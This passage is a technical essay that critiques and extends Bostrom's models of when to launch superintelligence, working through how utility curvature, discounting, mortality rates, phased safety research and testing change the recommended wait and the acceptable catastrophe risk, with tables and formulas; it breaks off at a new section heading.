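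Taken strictly, the full cup view would remove most of the benefit of a much longer life, though not all of it. A thirty-year-old can still die before seventy. With the constant death rates of Bostrom's model, she can expect 25.3 of the 40 years she needs to fill the cup, and after a successful launch she could expect 39.4. Her break-even risk is then 36 percent, or 68 percent if life after the launch is twice as good. With realistic death rates, which are low in early adulthood, she is more likely to reach seventy anyway and has less to gain from extra protection. An eighty-year-old has almost nothing at stake either way, except a better quality of life. Bostrom accepts that the full cup view would make the best launch date significantly later. (It also strengthens the claims of the young if a society gives priority to the worse off.)

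He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the problems that now come with it. Old people often live with several illnesses, pain, loneliness and the sense of being a burden, and they have little to look forward to, so more years like that may have limited appeal. But if they and their friends and family could return to full health, he sees no reason why a year should lose its value because they have already lived seventy.

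This is a persuasive answer to the full cup view, since the years after a successful launch are assumed to be healthy. It does less to explain away the curvature that economists have measured. Bleichrodt and Pinto considered whether their students valued later years less because they expected to be in worse health by then, despite instructions to assume constant health. If so, the curvature should have been stronger for years in good health than for years with migraine or back pain, because expected decline would take more away from good health. They did not observe this difference, and a student who lives another 23 years would still be only in her forties.

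Bostrom also appeals to old people's own preferences. Joel Tsevat and colleagues (1998) interviewed patients aged 80 or over at several hospitals and asked how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. The people who might have to make decisions for them consistently underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

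These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that extra years add little value after seventy. If more time were worth almost nothing to these patients, they should have been willing to give up several months of it for better health. Their representatives' mistaken guesses also suggest that this view appeals more to people imagining old age than to people living through it.

But the patients were deciding about a single year, when many of them had few left. Someone with concave utility could also want that year very much, because the first remaining year adds the most utility. Bostrom's model applies the utility function to all the years a person has left, as she sees them today, so the 900th year counts for little when she decides whether to risk a launch. If she lived to reach that year, it might matter to her as much as next year does now. The patients' answers are some reason to expect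 that it would, and to wonder whether a thirty-year-old is right to value her distant years so much less than her near ones.

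## How curvature changes the best time to launch

The option to wait for the risk to fall matters more than curvature does. Under Bostrom's main assumptions and linear utility, launching now is better than never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 72 percent. If people can also wait while research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, they should launch only once it is below 25 percent. Curvature lowers that threshold to about 21 percent.

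### The timing model

The model starts from a catastrophe risk of p0 today. Safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so after t years the risk is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

If g is 10 percent, r is 0.105.

The model then counts the discounted QALYs that someone alive today can expect. If a launch at time t kills everyone, she gets only the years before it:

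x_fail = A · (1 − e^(−Bt)).

If the launch succeeds, she gets those years and the life that follows:

x_success = x_fail + C · e^(−Bt).

Here A = q0/(m0 + ρ) is the value of never launching, and C = q1/(m1 + ρ) is the value of a successful launch today. B = m0 + ρ is the yearly rate at which mortality and discounting together reduce the value of anything in the future. With 3 percent discounting and doubled quality of life, A is 18.2 and C is 65.1, as before, and B is 0.055.

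The expected utility of launching at time t is

EU(t) = p(t) · u(x_fail) + (1 − p(t)) · u(x_success),

and the best launch date is the one that makes this as large as possible. (Both x_fail and x_success are averages, so the model treats the chance of dying during the wait as a certain loss of some time.)

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives an even chance of 65.1 discounted QALYs or nothing, for an average of 32.6. After ten years the risk is down to 17.4 percent. A success is then worth 45.3 discounted QALYs, and a failure still leaves the 7.7 from the ten years before it. The average is 38.7, so waiting ten years is better than launching now, though a different wait might be better still.

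### The best date under linear utility

With linear utility, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

r · p · C + q0 > B · (1 − p) · C.

The left side is what a person gains per year of waiting. Research lowers the risk by r · p, which raises her chance of the prize C, and she also lives an ordinary year of quality q0. The right side is what she loses. She has a 1 − p chance of getting the prize, and the prize shrinks at the rate B. When the two sides are equal, it is time to launch. Since q0 = A · B, the risk at that point is

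p_launch = (1 − A/C) · B/(B + r).

The risk at which it is best to launch is the product of two factors. The first is the break-even risk of 72 percent. The second reflects the option of waiting, and is 0.343 if risk falls by a tenth each year. The product is 24.7 percent. A risk of 50 percent takes 6.7 years to fall that far, while someone who starts below 24.7 percent should launch immediately.

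When research is slower, she should launch at a higher risk. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, she should launch once it is down to 61 percent. If research makes no progress, B/(B + r) equals 1, so the launch threshold equals the break-even risk.

No prize, however large, can raise the threshold above B/(B + r), whereas in the choice between now and never, a large enough prize justified almost any risk. Here, even someone offered an infinitely good life should wait if the risk is above 34.3 percent, because a short delay reduces the prize by only a small fraction and improves her odds of getting any of it.

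A commenter objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would make immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme settings. Bostrom correctly replied that this does not happen in the models with discounting and diminishing returns. With 3 percent discounting, a billion-year life would raise the launch threshold by only 0.2 percentage points.

The table below adds his assumptions one at a time for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

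| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, no discounting, same quality of life | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| With life also twice as good after a launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| With γ = 0.26 as well | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Nobody can measure how good life would be after superintelligence, but the assumption about it moves the best launch date by 4.6 years, and curvature moves the date back by 1.7 years.

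The effect of discounting depends on the quality of life after launch and the rate of safety progress. If quality of life stays the same, a higher discount rate always means a longer wait, because the centuries at stake count for less. Bostrom notes that the effect reverses when life after a launch is good enough, since an impatient person then wants the better life to begin sooner. In the linear model with quality doubled, a higher discount rate shortens the wait only if r is greater than m0 − m1, which here means the risk falls by more than about 2.4 percent a year. In his tables, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The same change lengthens the wait from 21.9 years to 31.4 when the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent each year.

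### What changes when utility is concave

For any smooth utility function, setting the derivative of EU(t) to zero gives

r · p · [u(x_success) − u(x_fail)] + p · u′(x_fail) · q0 · e^(−Bt) = (1 − p) · u′(x_success) · (BC − q0) · e^(−Bt).

The first term is the benefit of a safer launch. It equals the fall in risk multiplied by the difference in utility between success and failure, because a catastrophe takes away that entire difference.

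The right side is the loss from delay if the launch succeeds. A person who waits loses only a small part of a long life, at first about 2.6 discounted QALYs a year out of 65. This loss comes at the top of the range, where the utility curve is flattest, so it is multiplied by the low slope u′(x_success). Curvature therefore makes delay matter less relative to catastrophe. With a power function, losing 1 percent of x reduces utility by only about α percent. At γ = 0.26, delay counts for about a quarter less against catastrophe.

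The remaining term on the left covers the case in which the launch fails. Delaying the launch by a year gives a person one more year of life before the catastrophe. Under concave utility, that year has high utility if it is nearly all she gets, whereas linear utility values it the same as any other year.

If launching today carries a 20 percent risk of failure, it offers an 80 percent chance of 65.1 discounted QALYs and a 20 percent chance of zero. If everyone waits a year, a successful launch gives 62.6 and a failed one gives 0.97. Under linear utility, the risk must fall by 2.9 percentage points, to 17.1 percent, to make up for the delay. At γ = 0.26, a fall of 1.5 points, to 18.5 percent, is enough.

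A little over half of the difference arises because a year's delay loses only 2.9 percent of the value of success at γ = 0.26, compared with 3.9 percent under linear utility. The rest comes from the year before a failed launch, which is worth 4.5 percent of the value of success at γ = 0.26 but only 1.5 percent under linear utility. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, the risk falls by 2 percentage points. That is enough for someone with γ = 0.26 to wait 1.1 years, but too little for someone with linear utility, who launches immediately.

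Curvature affects the best time to launch even without discounting, whereas in the choice between launching now and never it mattered mainly because discounting had already reduced the gain from a successful launch. With a 50 percent initial risk, no discounting and no change in quality of life, raising γ from 0 to 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 11.7, a slightly larger change than in Bostrom's main model. Delay loses some proportion of the gain however large the gain is, and curvature reduces the weight of that proportional loss.

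### Recommended waits and the risk that remains

The next table gives the best wait before launch when the risk falls by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and quality of life doubles.

| Risk today | γ = 0 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | None | 1.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years |
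| 80% | 11.1 years | 11.9 years | 12.5 years | 13.0 years |
| 95% | 12.8 years | 13.5 years | 14.1 years | 14.5 years |
| 99% | 13.2 years | 13.9 years | 14.4 years | 14.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 24.7 percent by launch under linear utility and to 22.3, 20.6 and 19.4 percent under the three concave functions. Varying γ across Bostrom's whole range changes the launch date by a little over a year. If his estimate of γ already includes some discounting, and the corrected value is about 0.13, the wait is 7.5 years instead of 8.4.

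An error of this size would make little difference. At γ = 0.26, when the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting 8.4 years is as good as receiving 37.9 discounted QALYs for certain. Launching after 6.7 years, the best date under linear utility, is as good as 37.6, so using the wrong curve loses about three and a half months of healthy life. Launching immediately is as good as only 25.5, so for someone who accepts the rest of the model, knowing whether to wait matters far more than knowing γ.

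How many extra years curvature adds depends largely on the speed of research. The comparison below starts from a risk of 80 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait, γ = 0 | Wait, γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch, γ = 0 | Risk at launch, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 122.2 years | 122.6 years | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 1% | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 24.7% | 21.4% |
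| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 11.8 months | 1.0 year | 0.9% | 0.6% |

When research is fast, curvature lowers the risk at launch by roughly a fifth to slightly more than a quarter, and the extra reduction takes only weeks or months. When research lowers risk by 1 percent a year, curvature lowers the risk at launch by only a few percentage points, and that takes 4.6 years.

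Some shorter waits have little to do with safety. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the recommended wait at γ = 0.26 is 1.9 years, during which the risk falls only to 49.9 percent. Under the power function, the first years of a life that may be about to end have very high value, so expected utility is higher if people live those two years before launching.

At the slowest rate of research, the two utility functions give almost the same date. From a starting risk of 95 percent they both recommend a launch after 294.0 years. By then, according to the constant death rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the people alive today would still be living, and discounting would have cut the value of each remaining year to about 0.015 percent. The prize of 65.1 discounted QALYs has shrunk to the equivalent of about three minutes of healthy life now, on top of the 18.2 discounted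 QALYs already counted from the years before. Over a gain that small, any smooth curve is practically a straight line, so a concave function gives the same answer as a linear one. (The answer has little practical meaning, since the model ignores everyone born in the meantime.)

The same process makes the risk at launch higher for those who wait longer. When γ = 0.26 and risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who starts at a risk of 20 percent launches when it reaches 17.9 percent, and someone who starts at 99 percent launches at 21.6 percent. Under linear utility, everyone who waits launches at 24.7 percent.

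### Running the model again later

Under linear utility, if the best delay were three years today, it would be two years when the model was run again next year, because the risk would be lower and the launch threshold would be the same. One commenter had worried that a model that counts only living people might give a three-year delay every time it was run, so that the launch date would never arrive.

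The objection has some force under concave utility. Suppose people with γ = 0.26 start at a 50 percent risk, wait the recommended 8.4 years and then run the model again. The risk is now 20.6 percent, but the model no longer counts the years they have just lived. In the model, they would now be gambling everything they have left, so the best choice is to wait about fifteen months more. Each later rerun would add a further, shorter delay.

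In a footnote, Bostrom gives two possible causes of repeated postponement. People may discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people with influence over a launch may also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. His own utility function produces a mild version of the problem without either cause. Avoiding it would require counting the years people have already lived or committing to a launch date in advance.

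Another commenter re-coded the undiscounted linear model and found an error in one of the published waits. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3. The same commenter asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. With the longer wait, existing people would have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they chose the wait that was best for themselves.

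This is a much larger change than any value of γ in Bostrom's range produces. It also shows that expected years vary little around the best date, since moving the launch by ten years reduces them by only a tenth. A person who cares mostly about her own life, and a little about whether humanity continues, therefore has good reason to wait considerably past the model's best date.

### When safety progress comes in phases

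Bostrom thinks research would speed up sharply once developers had the actual system to study, so a constant rate of progress is a convenient simplification. His multiphase model divides the time before a launch into two parts. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of superintelligence exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause from then until the launch.

In Phase 2, the risk falls quickly at first and then more slowly. It falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. The rate is 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. Bostrom considers eight scenarios, which combine a Phase 1 of 0, 5, 10 or 20 years with a rate of 5 or 10 percent a year in the middle stages. The rates are illustrative and not based on measurements.

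Bostrom publishes results only for γ = 0.26, with his usual discounting and doubled quality of life, so his tables alone don't show the effect of curvature. But the linear rule is easy to apply to each stage. A person with linear utility keeps waiting while the risk is above 3.1 percent in the first stage of the pause, 11.6 percent in the second, and 37.3 percent in the third if progress there is 5 percent a year. The table compares the resulting pauses with Bostrom's for two scenarios, both with 5 percent progress in the middle stages.

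| Risk today | System exists now, γ = 0 | System exists now, γ = 0.26 | System in 5 years, γ = 0 | System in 5 years, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 11.4 months | 1.3 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 3.5 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
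| 99% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |

Many of the pauses end after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, when progress suddenly slows. Waiting is clearly worthwhile until each of these points and clearly not worthwhile immediately afterwards, so a moderate change in γ makes no difference. In 40 of the 56 cases Bostrom covers (seven starting risks in each of eight scenarios), linear utility gives the same pause as γ = 0.26, and in the others curvature adds about three years at most. His conclusion that a pause should usually last months or a few years therefore depends on the assumption that research achieves so much in the first 1.3 years, rather than on the utility function.

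If developers can also shorten Phase 1, doing so is often optimal in the model. When the system would otherwise take five years to build and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan at γ = 0.26 is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Under linear utility, the launch comes forward by about 4.1 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that hurrying sacrifices only research time. The model does not include the possibility that a race to build the system would make it more dangerous and so raise the starting risk.

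Curvature has a much larger effect if mortality falls before the launch. Suppose that the system exists now, the risk is 80 percent, and new treatments have already cut the death rate to the level that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The best pause then rises from 3.5 years to about 9.8 under linear utility, and from 6.3 years to 18.0 at γ = 0.26, so curvature adds more than eight years. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 30.2 percent under linear utility, and 25.5 percent at γ = 0.26. By that stage research removes only 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, so the drop from 30.2 to 25.5 percent takes most of a decade.

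### When tests can reveal the risk

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the decision-maker does not know the risk. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing the test. One result is therefore weak evidence of whether a fairly safe system is safe enough, but a series of failures is strong evidence of danger.

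The average starting risk is 50 percent, and it falls to 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. Because each result may change the plan, the model now produces a policy for when to launch and when to keep working, rather than a single best date. Bostrom computes this policy by working backwards in steps of 0.05 years.

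If the system exists now and the middle stage of progress runs at 5 percent a year, the average wait under the testing policy is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the launch by 1.15 years on average and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the middle stage runs at 10 percent a year, testing brings the launch forward by about two years but slightly raises the risk. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent.

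Bostrom writes that the testing model keeps the power function and the other assumptions of the multiphase model, but his figures for launches without tests do not fit that description. Someone who maximises expected utility and will learn nothing more about the risk needs to know only its average. If the average is 50 percent and the system exists now, she should wait exactly as long as someone who knows that the risk is 50 percent. The multiphase table gives that wait as 1.3 years with 5 percent progress in the middle stage and 4.1 years with 10 percent, but the testing table gives 3.9 and 6.3 years.

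Linear utility with 3 percent discounting and no improvement in quality of life reproduces the launch dates without testing in all eight scenarios, to within the model's time step. Bostrom probably computed this table with those settings by mistake. If so, the size of the gain from testing at γ = 0.26 is still unknown, and comparing the testing results with his other tables would mix the effect of curvature with the effect of a different assumption about quality of life.

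## How deaths during the delay enter the calculation

Bostrom's timing model treats people who die while waiting differently from people who die in a catastrophe at launch, though both groups lose the long life that a successful launch would have brought them. The model averages deaths during the delay into everyone's life expectancy before it applies the utility function, but it counts a catastrophe as a separate outcome in which people get almost nothing. Averaging first makes no difference if utility is linear, but if utility is concave, it makes deaths from delay look less serious than they are to the people who die.

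### The average life and the lives behind it

Suppose 1,000 people wait a year for a launch that is certain to succeed. With a hazard of 0.025, about 25 of them die before it. The other 975 then live another 1,400 years on average, so the average for the whole group is about 1,366 years.

Bostrom applies the utility function to that average, which treats each of the 1,000 people as losing 34 years from the end of a very long life. At γ = 0.26, this reduces utility by only 1.8 percent. In fact, 25 of them lose nearly all of that long life and the rest lose nothing. If we calculate the utility of each person's life first and then average the results, utility falls by 2.4 percent.

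The second method fits Bostrom's reasons for using a concave function, since the coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan is a gamble with a person's own life. If we averaged the outcomes before applying the function, someone with 40 years left would get 40 years whether she accepted or refused the flip, and concave utility could not explain why she refuses. A 2.5 percent chance of dying next year is the same kind of gamble at different odds.

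### Applying utility to each person's own life

Bostrom's paper does not consider this alternative, but it requires only a small change to his equations. Let u(t) be the utility of dying after t more years, and W(t) the expected utility of someone who is alive for a successful launch at that time. The gap between them, G = W(t) − u(t), is what a person loses by dying just before the launch or in it. Without discounting or any change in quality of life, waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

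r · p · G + p · u′(t) > (1 − p) · (m0 − m1) · G.

On the left, research saves some people from losing G in a catastrophe, and if the launch is going to fail anyway, everyone lives a little longer first. On the right, people who die while waiting lose the same G, provided the launch would have succeeded. (A successful launch lowers the death rate to m1 and not to zero, so only the difference between the two hazards counts.) Dividing by G gives the risk at which to launch:

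p_launch = (m0 − m1) / (m0 − m1 + r + u′(t)/G).

The size of the prize largely cancels out, and utility now matters only through u′(t)/G, the value of one more year before a failed launch as a fraction of everything at stake. With a prize of 1,400 years, that fraction is 0.0007 under linear utility and 0.0038 at γ = 0.26 after a year's wait. Both are far smaller than r, which is 0.105 when the risk falls by a tenth each year.

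For a launch about a year from now, the threshold risk is 18.6 percent under linear utility. At γ = 0.26, it falls to 18.2 percent if we apply utility to individual lives, and to 14.2 percent by Bostrom's method. So when there is no discounting and no gain in quality, nearly all the extra caution that seems to come from concave utility in his model comes from the order in which we average and apply utility. From a starting risk of 50 percent, concave utility adds a little over two years to the best wait by his method, but only about five weeks if we apply utility to individual lives.

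An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), compares the risk of deploying an advanced AI system with a constant background risk of extinction. Both dangers destroy the same future, so its value cancels out completely and does not affect the best deployment date. If λ is the yearly background risk and r is the yearly rate at which deployment risk falls, the best time to deploy is when deployment risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and deployment risk falling by a tenth each year, that is about 1 percent.

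In Bostrom's main model, with discounting and doubled quality, the order of averaging accounts for about half of the effect of curvature. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 6.7 years under linear utility, 7.6 years at γ = 0.26 with individual lives, and 8.4 years by his method. Some of the effect remains with individual lives because, under discounting, waiting also reduces the benefit to everyone who survives to receive it. For each survivor, this is a modest loss from a large total, and a concave function gives such a loss less weight.

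In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom writes that p could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Each person faces the same odds whether a launch has an 18 percent chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill a random 18 percent of people. But if we average the random deaths into life expectancy, as the model does with deaths during the wait, the threshold for the second kind of launch is 18.6 percent instead of 14.2 percent. The model is therefore more cautious mostly because people would die together. One can defend that extra caution, but not on the grounds that each person values additional years less and less.

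### Where the order makes no difference

The break-even risks for launching now or never survive this correction. With a constant hazard, a life that lasts L years on average has an expected utility of

Γ(1 + α) · L^α / α,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The factor Γ(1 + α) is the same for short and long lives, so it cancels out. With discounting and doubled quality, the two methods differ slightly, and the break-even risk rises from 61 to 62 percent.

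The now-or-never model has no waiting period, so every death in it comes either from the launch or at the end of a life whose length was always going to be uncertain. The timing model adds a delay during which some people die and others survive, then applies the utility function as if they had all shared the loss.

The cancellation is also weaker for utility functions that level off. If utility is exponential and the hazard is a constant m, the expected utility of a life is

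1/(m + κ),

which is the formula for life expectancy discounted at a yearly rate of κ. The threshold for a launch is the same too. With κ = 0.03 and no separate discounting, it is 15.1 percent, exactly what Bostrom's linear model gives with a 3 percent discount rate. A 1,400-year life is then worth only about 33 times as much as the next year, so an extra year before a possible catastrophe counts for far more than under the power function.

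Given this equivalence, someone who seems impatient may instead be risk-averse about how long she will live. In *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (2006), the economist Antoine Bommier similarly proposed risk aversion as a reason for people with uncertain lifespans to discount the future. If he is right, anyone who uses both a discount rate and a concave function in a model has to show that they represent two separate attitudes.

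### How many people die during the wait

Bostrom's yearly hazard of 0.025 is a larger problem than the order of averaging. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to a yearly death rate of 0.78 percent, so his model overstates deaths in the first year of delay by a factor of more than three.

A rate of 2.5 percent gives the life expectancy he wants, but the cost of a short delay depends on how many people die during it. For linear utility without discounting, the threshold at any time is

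p_launch = (h − m1)/(h + r),

where h is the death rate at that moment among the people the model counts. Life expectancy without superintelligence does not appear in the formula at all. Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.78 percent lowers today's threshold from 18.6 to 6.2 percent. At γ = 0.26 it falls from 18.2 to 6.1 percent with individual lives, and from 14.2 to 4.6 percent by Bostrom's method. With his discounting and doubled quality, the linear threshold falls from 24.7 to 15.7 percent.

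The death rate would rise above 0.78 percent over time, however, because Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive today. Births don't add young people to this group as they do in an ordinary population. In 30 years its youngest members will be 30, and its death rate will be well above the world's.

A simple way to represent this is to start the annual death rate at 0.78 percent and let it grow by about 3.6 percent a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The rate reaches 1.1 percent after ten years and 2.5 percent only after 32. About 9 percent of people die in the first decade, compared with 22 percent in Bostrom's model. This curve is an illustration, not a demographic forecast, but it matches both the number of people dying now and the life expectancy in Bostrom's model, which no constant death rate can do.

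The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Linear utility | γ = 0.26, individual lives | γ = 0.26, average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting or quality gain, hazard of 2.5% | 9.4 years | 9.5 years | 11.7 years |
| No discounting or quality gain, rising hazard | 14.8 years | 14.8 years | 16.6 years |
| 3% discounting and doubled quality, hazard of 2.5% | 6.7 years | 7.6 years | 8.4 years |
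| 3% discounting and doubled quality, rising hazard | 9.9 years | 10.9 years | 11.4 years |

The rising death rate adds three to five years in every column. Curvature adds a year or less if we apply utility to individual lives. Correcting both steps in Bostrom's main model lengthens the best wait from 8.4 to 10.9 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.6 to about 16 percent. The two corrections work in opposite directions, but the correction to the death rate has a much larger effect.

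Bostrom's estimate of 40 remaining years of life is, if anything, slightly too low. He subtracts the median age from life expectancy at birth, which is lowered by deaths in infancy and childhood, but a person who has reached 30 has already survived those years. A longer life expectancy would mean a slower rise in the death rate and a longer wait.

In his multiphase model, Bostrom tries doubling the hazard to 5 percent and cutting it to 1 in 1,400, but he does not try the rate at which people are dying now. For a system that exists today, with a 50 percent risk and progress of 5 percent a year in the middle stage of the pause, he finds that the best pause is 1.3 years with a hazard of 2.5 or 5 percent, and 6.3 years with a hazard of 1 in 1,400. With the rising hazard, his method at γ = 0.26 gives about 5.7 years. If the starting risk is 20 percent, it still gives 1.3 years.

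He also writes that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they might reasonably postpone a launch for 50 years. With five years at the old death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, as many people would die as in 9.5 years at the old rate. The same reasoning applies today, since waiting another decade would lead to well under half as many deaths as the model assumes.

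### Whose death rate

A commenter on Bostrom's post complained that the paper takes the stance of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The commenter mainly objected that the paper neglects other ways to extend life, but the description also fits the paper's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which is typical of people in their seventies in rich countries.

A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. If life after the launch were no better than life today and she did not discount the future, she would lose nothing from a year's delay at this age, and she should wait as long as research was lowering the risk at all. If she discounts the future at 3 percent and the launch would double her quality of life, delay postpones a better life, and under linear utility she should launch once the risk is below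 11 percent. For someone old or ill enough to have a yearly death rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 35 percent.

Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and secure, though he adds that an old person might accept some delay for the sake of her grandchildren. But he applies a single mortality hazard to everyone, so his calculation doesn't show how few people are old or sick. Most of those who would die during a delay of a few years are old or seriously ill, while a catastrophe at launch would kill everyone, including billions of people who could have waited decades at little risk.

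## What other utility functions and risk weights recommend

Most of Bostrom's results use a power function, under which a long enough life justifies almost any risk and the first moments of a person's remaining life have unlimited marginal value. Other functions avoid one or both of these problems. But functions that give similar results for ordinary lifespans can give completely different results for 1,400 years. A person can also value every year equally and still be cautious, by giving a chance of success less weight than its probability.

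### Exponential utility

With exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, the break-even risk is

p* = (e^(−κL0) − e^(−κL1)) / (1 − e^(−κL1)).

However long the new life is, the highest acceptable risk can't exceed e^(−κL0). For someone with 40 years left (L0 = 40) and a κ of 0.004, that limit is 85.2 percent. A new life of 60 years justifies a risk of 30.7 percent. One of 1,400 years justifies almost the same risk as an endless life. At a κ of 0.02, 60 years justify a risk of 21.2 percent, while 1,400 years and an endless life both justify 44.9 percent.

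These figures treat the lengths of life as certain. With constant death rates, the limit is m0/(m0 + κ), or 86 percent at the lower κ and 56 percent at the higher κ. This limit is higher than when lengths of life are certain because a risk-averse person gives up less when the 40 years she is risking are uncertain.

Bostrom chose κ so that the exponential and power functions would have the same relative risk aversion at the size of the prize, which is 65.1 discounted QALYs in his main model. Relative risk aversion is 0.26 everywhere under the power function and κx under the exponential, so κ is 0.26/65.1, or 0.004. At 18.2 discounted QALYs, the value of never launching, relative risk aversion under the exponential function is only 0.07. The exponential function is close to a straight line below the prize, and its break-even risk in the main model is 69 percent, closer to the 72 percent of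 linear utility than to the 61 percent of the power function.

A stricter test would be to choose κ so that both functions give the same break-even risk of 61 percent. This requires a κ of about 0.016, four times Bostrom's value. The table shows the optimal delay when the risk falls by a tenth each year, with his usual discounting and doubled quality of life.

| Risk today | Linear | Power, γ = 0.26 | Exponential, κ = 0.004 | Exponential, κ = 0.016 |
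|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 1.1 years | None | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 7.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 11.7 years | 13.3 years |
| 95% | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 13.3 years | 14.8 years |
| 99% | 13.2 years | 14.4 years | 13.7 years | 15.1 years |

The linear, power and κ = 0.004 columns match Bostrom's published tables. He concludes that the power and exponential functions give broadly similar timelines, and that holds for either κ. However, which function is more cautious depends on how one matches them.

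He adds that exponential utility can be much more cautious when the prize is very large, because relative risk aversion, κx, grows with the prize. With no discount rate and no gain in quality, a prize of 1,400 years and a κ of 0.004 give a relative risk aversion of 5.6. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 25.3 years, compared with 11.7 under the power function and 9.4 under linear utility.

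Most of that caution comes from averaging deaths during the wait into everyone's life expectancy. In Bostrom's model, nearly half the people now alive would have died by year 25. But the average life after a successful launch would still be about 760 years, where utility is so near its ceiling that those deaths reduce the utility of success by only 4 percent. If we apply the same exponential function to each person's own life instead, the best wait is 9.7 years.

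### Two functions in between

Two other simple functions rise more slowly than the power function but don't flatten as abruptly as the exponential. One is u(x) = x/(x + k), where k is the length of life that has half the value of an endless one. Its break-even risk is

p* = (1 − L0/L1) · k/(k + L0),

which is the linear cut-off multiplied by a fixed fraction. If k is 100 years, the fraction for someone with 40 years left is 100/140. She would accept a risk of 23.8 percent for a life of 60 years, 69.4 percent for 1,400 years and 71.4 percent for an endless life.

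The other is u(x) = log(1 + x/k), with a break-even risk of

p* = 1 − log(1 + L0/k) / log(1 + L1/k).

With k at 100 years, this utility function justifies a risk of death of up to 28.4 percent for 60 years of life and 87.6 percent for 1,400 years. The function has no upper bound, so an endless life would justify any risk short of certain death.

Like the expo-power function, x/(x + k) and the logarithm have a realistic pattern of risk aversion. As lives get longer, aversion to a fixed gamble falls, while relative risk aversion rises from 0 towards 2 for x/(x + k) and from 0 towards 1 for the logarithm.

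The value of 100 years for k is only an example. In the study by Stiggelbout and colleagues, the median former cancer patient thought 4 healthy years as good as an even chance of 10 years or death. To compare the functions, we can choose each one's parameter to match his answer exactly, then calculate how much risk he would accept if he had 40 years left.

| Function fitted to the same answer | 60 years | 1,400 years | Endless life |
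|---|---|---|---|
| Power, γ = 0.24 | 26.4% | 93.2% | 100% |
| log(1 + x/k), k = 8 years | 16.3% | 65.3% | 100% |
| x/(x + k), k = 20 years | 11.1% | 32.4% | 33.3% |
| Exponential, κ = 0.082 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The same answer about ten years is therefore compatible with accepting a 93 percent risk of death for 1,400 years and with refusing a 4 percent risk. The functions already differ widely for a life of 60 years, a length researchers could easily ask people about. For example, someone who would take a 20 percent risk to have 60 years instead of 40 doesn't fit the exponential function in the last row.

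### What a ceiling costs

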